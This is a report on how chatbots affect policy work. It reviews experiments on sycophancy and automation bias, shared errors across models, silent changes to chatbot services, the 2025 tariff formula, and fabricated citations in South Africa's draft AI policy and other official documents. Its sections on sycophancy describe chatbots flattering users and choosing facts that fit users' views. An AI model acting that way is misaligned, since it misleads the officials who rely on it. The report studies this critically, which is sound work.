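Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% expected such a chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings. Only six predicted both that it would pull people back from their initial leanings and that sycophancy itself would push them further towards those leanings. The experts understood the chatbot's behaviour better than its effect on people, so finding flattering passages in an official's chat history is not enough to show that the official was misled.

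### How both results can hold

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Disputes with another person | 30 decisions, many with money at stake |
| Comparison | Approving advice against disapproving advice | An ordinary chatbot against no chatbot |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right and willingness to make amends | The choice made, and its accuracy where there was a correct answer |
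| Result | Approval made people surer they were right and less willing to make amends | Choices moved away from the initial leaning |

The findings do not contradict each other, because the studies used different comparisons. Their results on what people prefer are also compatible, since people may like some agreement without wanting ever more of it. Participants in the Science study trusted the approving chatbot more than one that told them they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable.

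The conversations also differ in subject. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the most useful thing it could add is how the other person might see the matter. The approving replies were less likely to mention this. In a decision task, even an agreeable chatbot can supply a missing calculation. One participant was deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund shared with two strangers, and leaned towards giving little. The ordinary chatbot called caution understandable, but also calculated that all three would end up with $3.60 each if everyone gave everything. He gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning gave nothing after the more sycophantic version encouraged him to trust his instincts. Two conversations prove little, but they show that a chatbot can approve of a user's leaning with or without adding useful information.

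Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreement or flattery did. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that Rathje and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about political attitudes that year. A chatbot told to validate people's views on subjects such as gun control made those views 2.7 percentage points more extreme, while an ordinary one had no significant effect. In another experiment, validation made views more extreme than disagreement did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Selecting facts that suit the user seems to do more harm than flattery.

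Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why selected facts can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that congestion charges usually work or usually fail. If they usually work, traffic fell in 80% of the cities that tried one, and if they usually fail, it fell in 40%. Three cities chosen at random, all with less traffic, should raise her confidence that charges usually work from 50% to 89%. But if the chatbot chose those cities because they fitted her view, her confidence should stay at 50%, since it could have found three such cities whether charges usually work or not. If she treated them as a random sample, she would be far too confident, even though every fact was true.

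Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of agreeable advice with a puzzle in which people try to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Examples chosen to fit a participant's guess made the participant more confident but no closer to finding the rule. Random examples that fitted the real rule were more useful because some of them contradicted the guess.

Policy work can resemble either kind of experiment. Estimating the cost of a bus scheme is much like one of the decision tasks. When an official defends a scheme she has designed and promised to her minister, the situation may be closer to the quarrel, because she has something to lose by being wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more damage where a person's identity or self-esteem is at stake.

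### An unfamiliar policy

The experiment closest to policy work is *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered study posted in August that has not yet been through peer review. It concerns ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants got information from an AI search tool under one of four conditions:

- information in favour of ranked-choice voting, in a neutral tone
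- information in favour, in a highly sycophantic tone
- information against, in a neutral tone
- information against, in a highly sycophantic tone

The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to the policy, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. In this study, "sycophancy" meant the tone of the messages. The researchers fixed the slant in advance, so a participant who favoured ranked-choice voting could receive flattery together with arguments against it. A chatbot that adapts to its user would be more likely to combine flattery with arguments the user already believes.

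A Syracuse University web page, apparently for the same experiment, describes a "Policy Assistant AI" that drew on separate collections of documents for and against the policy. Participants were to exchange three to five messages with it. An official who turns on web search is in a similar position, because the pages the chatbot happens to find may influence her more than its manner.

People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the tone. People who thought machines were objective or accurate were more easily swayed by slanted information. Surprisingly, those with more prior trust in AI were less easily swayed, so a department can't identify its most vulnerable staff just by asking who trusts AI.

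Slanted advice can also make people choose an option that is plainly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered participants two virtual funds, one of which was better in every respect, in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Telling officials that an AI company has a stake in a proposed rule may therefore not be enough to protect them from its chatbot's advice on that rule.

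### Automation bias

Sycophancy is a fault in the advice, whereas automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's answers, is a fault in how people use it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, distinguish two kinds of error:

- **Errors of commission:** a person acts on wrong advice. An official might write that her ministry can cap rents because the chatbot told her so, when the power belongs to local councils.
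- **Errors of omission:** a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. She might ask for the legal risks of the cap, get a list that leaves out property rights, and never consult a lawyer about them.

Errors of commission are easier to trace than errors of omission because they leave something in the document to check, such as a reference that nobody looked up. A sycophantic chatbot could make both more likely, since people have little reason to question an answer that confirms what they already thought.

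The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew did not accept this and shot it down. A department that only tells its staff to distrust chatbots could lead them to make this mistake instead.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The report also cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions shifted towards the views the chatbot suggested. An official who uses a chatbot only to improve her wording may therefore change her opinion of the policy she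 is writing about.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

There appears to be no published experiment in which officials or policy analysts take a chatbot's advice on a policy choice. The nearest recent one, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers averaged about four years' experience, and the rules they apply are complicated enough that a chatbot could plausibly help.

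Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies and what counts as income. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were right, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
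|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, but on the easy questions a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. If 75% of caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly alone, only about 25% would do so after seeing the wrong suggestion. Many evidently gave up answers they would otherwise have got right, which is an error of commission.

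Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those who received only correct suggestions scored 65%. That was far better than the 22% they would probably have scored alone, but they could have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". When the suggestions were 80% to 93% accurate, the caseworkers' final answers were less accurate than the suggestions. Requiring a person to review every answer does not guarantee a better result if that person cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones.

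The caseworkers in the test could not converse with the chatbot, so they could not ask for a source or challenge a suggestion, and it could not adapt to their views. Experts had also verified the answer to every question. Policy choices seldom have a verified answer, so an analyst may find it even harder to learn when to trust a chatbot.

A registered trial in Sri Lanka may provide evidence on government officials. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) examines whether a specialised AI tool helps officials use research when they make policy. The trial is due to run until January 2028. The OECD has warned that civil servants who design policy with AI may develop automation bias or follow its advice selectively.

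### What experienced analysts might do differently

Knowledge of a subject probably offers some protection, as it did for people who had already heard of ranked-choice voting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on AI advice and found that many of those showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Of the seven studies in which specialists did the kind of task they do at work, three found only weak evidence of automation bias and four found none.

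Kahn and colleagues found something similar among 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets identified military targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and they were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. West Point's teaching about AI may explain the difference, but so might the kind of people it admits. The cadets were also students rather than experienced officers, and the algorithm's advice did not include persuasive prose.

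Experience could also make matters worse. Analysts who have worked on rent control for ten years may reveal their position throughout a prompt, and they can lose standing by abandoning it. Neither of the year's two main experiments on sycophancy reproduced that pressure to hold a position. They also used short conversations, whereas an analyst may consult the same chatbot for months and find it right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As chatbots improve, analysts may get less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

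These experiments also tested only individuals, whereas several people work on a policy brief. A sceptical colleague might catch a chatbot's error, or might assume that the analyst had already checked. To find out, researchers would have to give real teams the same policy file, plant a false claim in some of the chatbot's answers and leave a serious risk out of others, then check whether the final brief repeated the claim or missed the risk. They would also need teams working without a chatbot, because people miss risks on their own too.

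An analyst can watch for the effect in her own work by writing down her recommendation, her confidence in it and the best argument against it before she opens the chatbot. Afterwards she notes what changed and which fact changed it. If her confidence has risen from 60% to 85% but she cannot name a new fact she has checked, she should go back to 60%.

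## Asking several chatbots and counting their agreement

An analyst who suspects that a chatbot's answer merely reflects her own view can ask several other chatbots the same question. Agreement among them can make the answer look safer than it is, because chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text and so may make the same mistakes.

### Forty presidential actions, scored for a month

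*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured how much chatbots agree about policy. Vasilyev used the ordinary consumer products, as an official would, and opened a new temporary chat each time. He tested five configurations, which were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two settings for how much effort the model puts into an answer.

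Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, each configuration scored 40 actions taken by US administrations from Obama's to Trump's second. The scores, from −5 to +5, rated each action's net effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population over 50 years. A score of −3, for example, meant roughly 10,000 to 50,000 lives lost or a loss of 0.3–1% of national income. The chatbots also scored 15 hypothetical reforms, such as fixed terms for Supreme Court judges, from 1 to 5. They gave a confidence rating and a short comment with every score. Vasilyev collected 16,500 judgements in total.

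All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones, and all five ranked the four in the same order. The overall averages were +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, they gave opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons and differed by more than one point in 12%. Two consecutive runs of Gemini gave opposite signs almost as often, in nearly 4% of cases. The chatbots disagreed much more about a few actions. Scores for Trump's reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged across the whole scale, and Biden's expansion of asylum admissions received a positive score 54% of the time and a negative one 29% of the time.

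The five configurations were not fully separate advisers. Three of the ten pairs compare one Claude configuration with another, and the two Opus settings differed by only 0.38 points on average, about as much as either setting differed between two runs. All other pairs differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

The shared ranking of administrations also rests on fewer than 40 separate judgements, because the list includes both joining and leaving the Iran nuclear deal. A favourable view of that one agreement therefore raises Obama's average and lowers Trump's.

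The prompt may have contributed too. It named the administration beside every action, and Vasilyev did not test the prompt without the names. Some of the descriptions also contained judgements, such as "downplaying of the virus" for the first Trump administration's pandemic response and "credited with several hundred thousand US lives saved" for Biden's vaccination campaign. Claude Opus 5 had also helped select the actions it later scored.

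### Changes behind the same product name

Most of the chatbots' judgements drifted little during the month. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini and the Claude configurations had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the usual difference between two chatbots on the same day. But Vasilyev found three occasions when the service changed and the judgements changed with it.

| Chatbot | Dates | What a user could see | What changed |
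|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, both settings | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | Scores of zero rose from at most 2.5% of the total to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, and confidence fell by about half a point |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Nothing, unless the user asked for its knowledge cutoff, which it gave as August 2026 instead of January | Scores of zero rose from 2.1% to 4.6%, and the reforms received lower scores |
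| Mistral | From 27 September | A renamed privacy option and, a day later, the loss of the separate Think option | The average size of its scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its confidence from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5 |

Mistral had documented its move to a new interface but does not state which model now runs behind the Think setting. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under Sonnet's name on the six days. He could not explain the Opus episode, which ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Because he had picked the unusual days after seeing the data, he also compared all days before the release with all days after it. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

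Both Sonnet and Opus were giving altered answers on 18, 19 and 21 September, so anyone who checked one against the other on those days would have been comparing two affected services.

After Mistral's change, its scores for the presidential actions moved 40% closer to the average of the other four configurations. A researcher counting agreement would have seen a stronger consensus at the end of September than in the middle, because one company had changed its product.

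Cen and colleagues (2025) put questions to a dozen models nearly every day around the 2024 US election. Some answers shifted gradually and others changed abruptly, not always at the time of a known update.

Vasilyev advises checking an important judgement with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. An institute could also keep ten old policy questions and repeat them to the chatbot whenever it needs an important judgement. A sharp shift in the answers would suggest that the service had changed. Asking about the knowledge cutoff is quicker, but it would have missed the Opus episode because the model gave the same cutoff every day.

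### When agreement is evidence

Repeating a question shows how much a chatbot's answers vary at random, but it cannot reveal an error that is present every time. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too high will do so every morning, and a second set with the same fault will give the same wrong weight. Vasilyev makes this point about his own results under the heading "Robustness is not correctness". He had no correct scores to compare the chatbots' scores with, and nobody will know the 50-year effect of the 2010 health insurance law until 2060.

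The chatbots may have agreed about the four administrations because the evidence supports their judgement. They may instead have agreed because they share a political leaning, since most of the studies Vasilyev cites on models' own positions place them left of centre, or because they were responding to the same loaded descriptions. Any of the three could have produced the same scores. The business chatbots that recommended differentiation to almost every company also agreed with one another.

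Agreement is good evidence if each adviser is right more often than chance and their errors are mostly independent. Suppose five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and an analyst initially considers yes and no equally likely. If the advisers' errors are independent and all five answer yes, the probability that yes is correct is 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 99%. If the five always make the same errors, the probability is still only 70%.

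Most groups of advisers fall between these extremes. When they give numerical estimates, such as the cost of a bus scheme, a standard formula shows how many independent advisers the group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the correlation of their errors. r is 0 when knowing one adviser's error doesn't help you predict another's, and 1 when their errors rise and fall together.

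The formula gives the number of independent advisers whose average would have the same variance (a measure of spread) as the average of n advisers with correlated errors. If each adviser's error has a variance of σ², the average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If the errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

Five chatbots with r = 0 count as five advisers, since 5 / 1 = 5. With r = 0.6, they count as about 1.5 advisers, since 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4. Asking more chatbots then hardly helps. A hundred would count as about 1.7 advisers, and no number of chatbots could count as more than 1/r, which is also about 1.7.

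The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also leaves out any constant error. If every chatbot underestimates every building cost by 10%, their average will be 10% too low even if r is zero.

### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure shared errors only where they know the right answer, so the available figures come from exams, calculations and forecasts rather than policy judgements.

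The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on harder questions, models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

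Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate chatbots are therefore likely to be the least independent of one another, which limits their value as second opinions.

These comparisons probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. A fault in the answer key would also make several correct models appear to share a mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses the first problem with a stricter baseline. For each question, it estimates how often other models' wrong answers coincide, then checks whether a particular pair matches more often than that.

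More recent models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because it included weaker models, and a user without the answer key would not have known which model was best.

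The formula applies more directly to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. At that average, the three models count as about 1.2 independent advisers. The paper puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would count as between 1.9 and 2.5 independent advisers.

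The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from earlier research. When an event that seemed 90% likely doesn't happen, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so shared errors depend partly on the questions asked. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found weaker correlations between models on 500 everyday calculation problems. They ranged from about 0.38 for some pairs that included Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. These correlations measure how far two models get the same problems right and wrong, not whether they give the same wrong number. The r of 0.6 in the worked example is within the measured range, but nobody knows the figure for questions such as whether a rent cap would reduce building.

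Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one chatbot check another's work. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' exam answers. The markers scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, because they marked as correct any wrong answer that they would also have given. They inflated scores especially for models from the same company.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

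On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on dozens of countries. Many people concluded that officials had used a chatbot to set them, because several chatbots proposed much the same rule for doing so.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade policy, published the method. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* argues that foreign tariffs, regulations and taxes keep American goods out, and that measuring the effect of tens of thousands of such policies one by one would be "complex, if not impossible". USTR instead calculated the tariff that would bring US trade with each country into balance. With ε as a positive number, the formula is:

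tariff = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is US imports from the country and x is US exports to it. ε measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises, and φ is the share of a tariff that is passed on to import prices. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, which multiply to 1, so the formula simplifies to the trade deficit divided by imports. According to Axios' *Trump's surprisingly simple tariff math* (2025), the administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%.

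USTR's *Vietnam*, its page on trade with the country, puts total goods trade in 2024 at $149.5 billion and US exports at $13.0 billion, which leaves imports of $136.5 billion. The calculation is then:

1. Deficit: 136.5 − 13.0 = $123.5 billion.
2. Deficit divided by imports: 123.5 / 136.5 = 90%.
3. Half of that: 45%.

The announced tariff was 46%, so the administration probably rounded up or used slightly different data. The rule also works for China. Treasury & Risk (2025) gives a deficit of $295 billion on imports of $438 billion, and half of that ratio rounds to the announced 34%.

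The Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) describes how the suspicion arose. The writer Rohit Krishnan asked ChatGPT for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would put the United States on an even playing field over its trade deficit. ChatGPT suggested dividing the deficit by imports. Krishnan reported the same answer from Gemini, Claude and Grok. Fortune (2025) reports that the technology site The Verge got similar results in its own test.

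The answers varied more than this suggests. The Claude answer printed in the Washington Examiner divides the deficit by imports plus exports. For Vietnam, that gives 83% instead of 90%, and a tariff of 41% after halving.

The chatbots' agreement also owed much to the questions, which asked for an easy rule based on the deficit. Few such rules are possible, because any of them has to adjust the deficit for the amount of trade. People also wrote their prompts after the announcement, when they knew what they were looking for. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports that one user told ChatGPT to set a minimum of 10%. ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the method ignored retaliation and supply chains.

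Nobody has shown that an official used a chatbot. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* reports that the commerce secretary denied it after an interviewer asked about the remote islands on the list. But the administration never gave a clear account of who wrote the formula. The White House first credited the president's Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman, Stephen Miran, then attributed it to "someone else in the administration".

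People could easily have come up with a rule this simple. The National Taxpayers Union, an American campaign group, cites news reports that officials from several agencies prepared various formulas and Trump chose one based only on trade balances. Fortune (2025) cites a Washington Post report that he personally insisted on it, and quotes an economist who says Trump has seen trade deficits as losses since the 1980s. In *Will Malignant Stupidity Kill the World Economy?*, the economist Paul Krugman guessed that a junior official had put the formula together in a couple of hours, though he also mentioned the chatbots' similar answers.

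The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of chatbot use. Suppose an official who consulted a chatbot would arrive at this rule 80% of the time, and one who worked alone under the same instructions would do so 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that officials had used a chatbot should raise that estimate to only 25% after seeing the rule.

The chatbots' agreement is equally weak evidence that the rule is sound. They may have repeated a rule that is common online, as Gizmodo suggests. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that a trade deficit reveals a country's trade barriers. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (AEI, 2025) also points out an error within the formula. The study that USTR cited for φ supports a value of about 0.945 rather than 0.25, as one of its authors has confirmed. With the higher value, Vietnam's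 tariff would have been about 12%. A White House official replied that the calculation rightly used retail prices, but USTR's text defines φ in terms of import prices.

### What a second chatbot adds

A second chatbot is most useful when it disagrees with the first. If one answers that a ministry can cap rents and another answers that only local councils can, the analyst knows which law to read. If she had asked only one, she might not have thought to check.

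In the Colombian law test, the majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the correct answer. A majority vote discards that answer, but an analyst can recover it by reading the minority answers and looking up the law. With 15 models, there will often be a dissenter even when the majority is right, so she can use dissent only to decide what to check.

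A researcher who consults a second chatbot should choose one from another company, since a second setting of Claude Opus added little in Vasilyev's study. She should also leave the first chatbot's answer out of the prompt, because it could influence the second's.

For estimates, she can ask each chatbot for its assumptions as well as its figure. If one gives an estimate that free buses would raise passenger numbers by 5% and the other gives 20%, the figures may be based on evidence from different cities, and she can find out which city is more like her own.

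In its guidelines, AlgorithmWatch treats agreement among chatbots as a possible sign of shared influence. Even when they agree, a researcher still has to check the claims on which her recommendation depends. If the chatbots also give similar reasons, that adds little reassurance. Vasilyev found that a program comparing only the wording of comments could usually match one chatbot's comments on an action with another's, though this is partly because any comment on the subject would use some of the same words.

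Independence comes from information or experience that the chatbots lack. A housing official can ask builders which sites they would abandon under a rent cap, or examine planning applications from a city that introduced one. In the tariff case, economists read the study that USTR had cited and found that USTR had used the wrong value of φ. Asking more chatbots for an easy rule would not have revealed the error, because the rules they proposed did not include φ.

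By the same formula, with r = 0.6, going from one chatbot to five raises the effective number of advisers from 1 to about 1.5. Adding one equally accurate specialist whose errors are unrelated to the chatbots' raises it to about 2.5, about twice the gain from the four extra chatbots. To get the full benefit, the analyst has to give the specialist's estimate about 40% of the weight. Counting it as one of six equal votes brings the effective number to only 2.

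The specialist must also form her view before she sees the chatbots' answers. If she prepared for the meeting by asking ChatGPT the same question, the analyst may just be getting the first chatbot's answer again.

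## Invented sources in official policy documents

Readers of a policy paper can rarely tell whether a chatbot slanted the advice behind it, but they can look up its references. Chatbots can cite works that do not exist, and such citations have exposed careless use of chatbots in several governments. South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI in April 2026 because it contained fabricated citations. iAfrica, a news site that covers technology in Africa, describes this as the first time a government has formally withdrawn an official document over AI fabrications.

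### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies based the draft on a 2024 framework and 32 submissions about it. According to acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026), the draft proposed several new bodies, including a national AI commission, an ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. The draft had 86 pages and 67 references.

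Officials used ChatGPT while editing the draft but did not disclose it. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, says he gave robust feedback from the first version onwards. He did not check the references because he assumed that honest staff would declare any reliance on AI, as he explained in an interview reported in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He trusted his colleagues too much, but this was not automation bias, because he did not know that anyone had used a chatbot.

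Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026. The department published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment.

On 24 April, the civil rights group Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft, including six sources that did not exist. The news outlet News24 reported on the false references the next day. Some of the references named real journals. The editors of three of these journals, including AI & Society, told News24 that they had never published the articles, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*.

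Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and the department suspended two officials within days.

Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee on 26 May that the references traced back to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. But when the committee's chair asked whether the false references had come from that document, she would not confirm it while the investigation continued. MPs asked how the errors had survived drafting, review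 and approval, and whether two officials could account for a failure on that scale. Malatsi acknowledged "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports, and a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June made it official. Malatsi had meanwhile appointed seven unpaid experts, led by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, to review the draft. The department planned to send a new version to Cabinet in November and publish it for comment in January 2027.

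South Africa's timetable for redrafting its AI policy has slipped. The public will not see the new draft before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). The drafting team has until 30 November to give the draft to the minister. MPs expected an update on 17 November, but the acting director-general was at a technology festival and the official who came had no mandate to lead the delegation, so the committee deferred the item (iAfrica, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

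In May, the department expected to finish investigating the two officials within 60 days. The investigation was still under way while Malatsi was waiting for the expert panel's preliminary report, according to SABC News' *Malatsi expects revised AI policy report within weeks*. The World Bank has since left South Africa off a map of economies with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal.

### Other governments and their consultants

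The table compares five similar cases. Most of the details come from iAfrica. The last case comes from Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes the judge's opinion.

| Document | Error found | Who found it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government report on children's health, May 2025 | Studies that did not exist, and wrong authors and journals | Journalists, including The Washington Post | The White House called the errors "formatting issues"; a revised version appeared within hours |
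| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | False references and, according to academics, fabricated quotations | Academics and the Australian Financial Review | Deloitte attributed the errors to generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of its fee |
| Deloitte's healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador | False references | The Independent, a Canadian news outlet | Deloitte corrected the references and reissued the report |
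| Two threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | Researchers at a German university | ENISA admitted the errors and corrected some links |
| US funding notices for teen-pregnancy programmes, June 2026 | Of seven references, two invented and three credited to the wrong journals | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | A federal judge criticised the references in his opinion of 19 August |

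iAfrica gives Deloitte's Australian refund as $290,000 out of $440,000. But 440,000 Australian dollars were worth about 290,000 US dollars at the time, so the smaller figure is probably the whole fee in American currency.

Outsiders found the errors in every case, and only after publication. This does not show that internal checks always fail, because false references that officials catch in a draft never make the news.

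### How a model composes a reference

References follow a fixed pattern of author, year, title and journal. A model that writes one without looking anything up predicts each part from the parts before it, as it does with any other text. A famous article is cited so often and so consistently in the training text that the correct details are usually the most likely ones. For an obscure article, the model may combine a researcher who works on the subject, a title made of the field's usual words and a journal that publishes such work.

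Suppose a model gets each of four details in a reference (author, title, journal and year) right 90% of the time. If these errors were independent, only 66% of its references would be right in all four details, and the other 34% would look just as convincing.

The American funding notices contain references of this kind. Three of these references name real authors and give titles close to those of the authors' published articles, but cite different journals.

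When a chatbot searches the web, the software adds real pages to the prompt, so the model can copy a title and link instead of composing them. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, calls basing claims on retrieved sources the design choice "most associated with lower fabrication". But the model may still attach a real link to a claim that the page does not support, which is harder to catch than an invented work. For example, when Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT for the legal views of ten states, the link it gave led to a real document on another subject.

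A chatbot with a search tool can also spread old fabrications by finding a false reference in a published document and citing it again. If the Chilean document did contain the false references, officials spread them in much the same way without such a tool.

Chatbots seem to invent less when users supply the document. CGIAR, an international agricultural research network, had ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot summarise six of its studies and reviews for four donors. Claude scored highest for accuracy and did not invent findings. A third of ChatGPT's summaries needed substantial revision, mainly because they were superficial or contained too little about the donor's interests. Only one team member scored the summaries, so the comparison is rough.

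### How often models invent references

The figures for 2023 and 2025 below come from studies that George cites, and the 2026 range from a study that CGIAR cites.

| Year | Model | References to works that did not exist | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 55% | Substantive errors in 43% of references to real works |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 18% | Substantive errors in 24% of references to real works |
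| 2025 | GPT-4o | About 20% | More than half of all references invented or inaccurate |
| 2026 | 13 models | 14% to 95% | Not given |

The 2023 figures imply that about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors. The two studies may have covered subjects of different difficulty, so GPT-4o's 20% does not show that models stopped improving after GPT-4. The 2025 study, on mental health, found more fabrication on specialised topics than on well-known ones. This is a problem for policy researchers, who are more likely to ask a chatbot for sources on a narrow subject than on one they could look up in a textbook.

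The 2026 range is too wide for an official to know what to expect. CGIAR does not give separate rates by model or topic, and neither CGIAR nor George specifies whether the models could search the web. But even the lowest rate is high for a policy paper. If 14% of a model's references are invented and the errors are independent, a list of ten has a 22% chance of containing no invented work.

### What a false reference proves

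If a cited work does not exist, nobody who prepared the document can have opened it. A reader then has good reason to doubt that anyone opened the other sources either.

A false reference does not prove that a chatbot wrote the policy. TimesLIVE's *Two officials suspended over AI-generated draft AI policy* (2026) calls the whole South African draft AI-generated in its headline, but the department has confirmed only that officials used ChatGPT for editing. An official could write the whole text and then ask a chatbot for references, or copy false ones from another paper. People also garbled and invented references before chatbots existed.

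The American children's health report offers more direct evidence of chatbot use. The Washington Post found that dozens of the report's footnotes contained a tag associated with ChatGPT's citations. The tags suggest that ChatGPT supplied those links, but not that it wrote the text around them.

A policy with false references may still be a good one. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs faced this question shortly before the two AI policy officials were suspended, after News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in the department's white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports that the references were listed at the end but never cited in the text. The department said the policy was unaffected.

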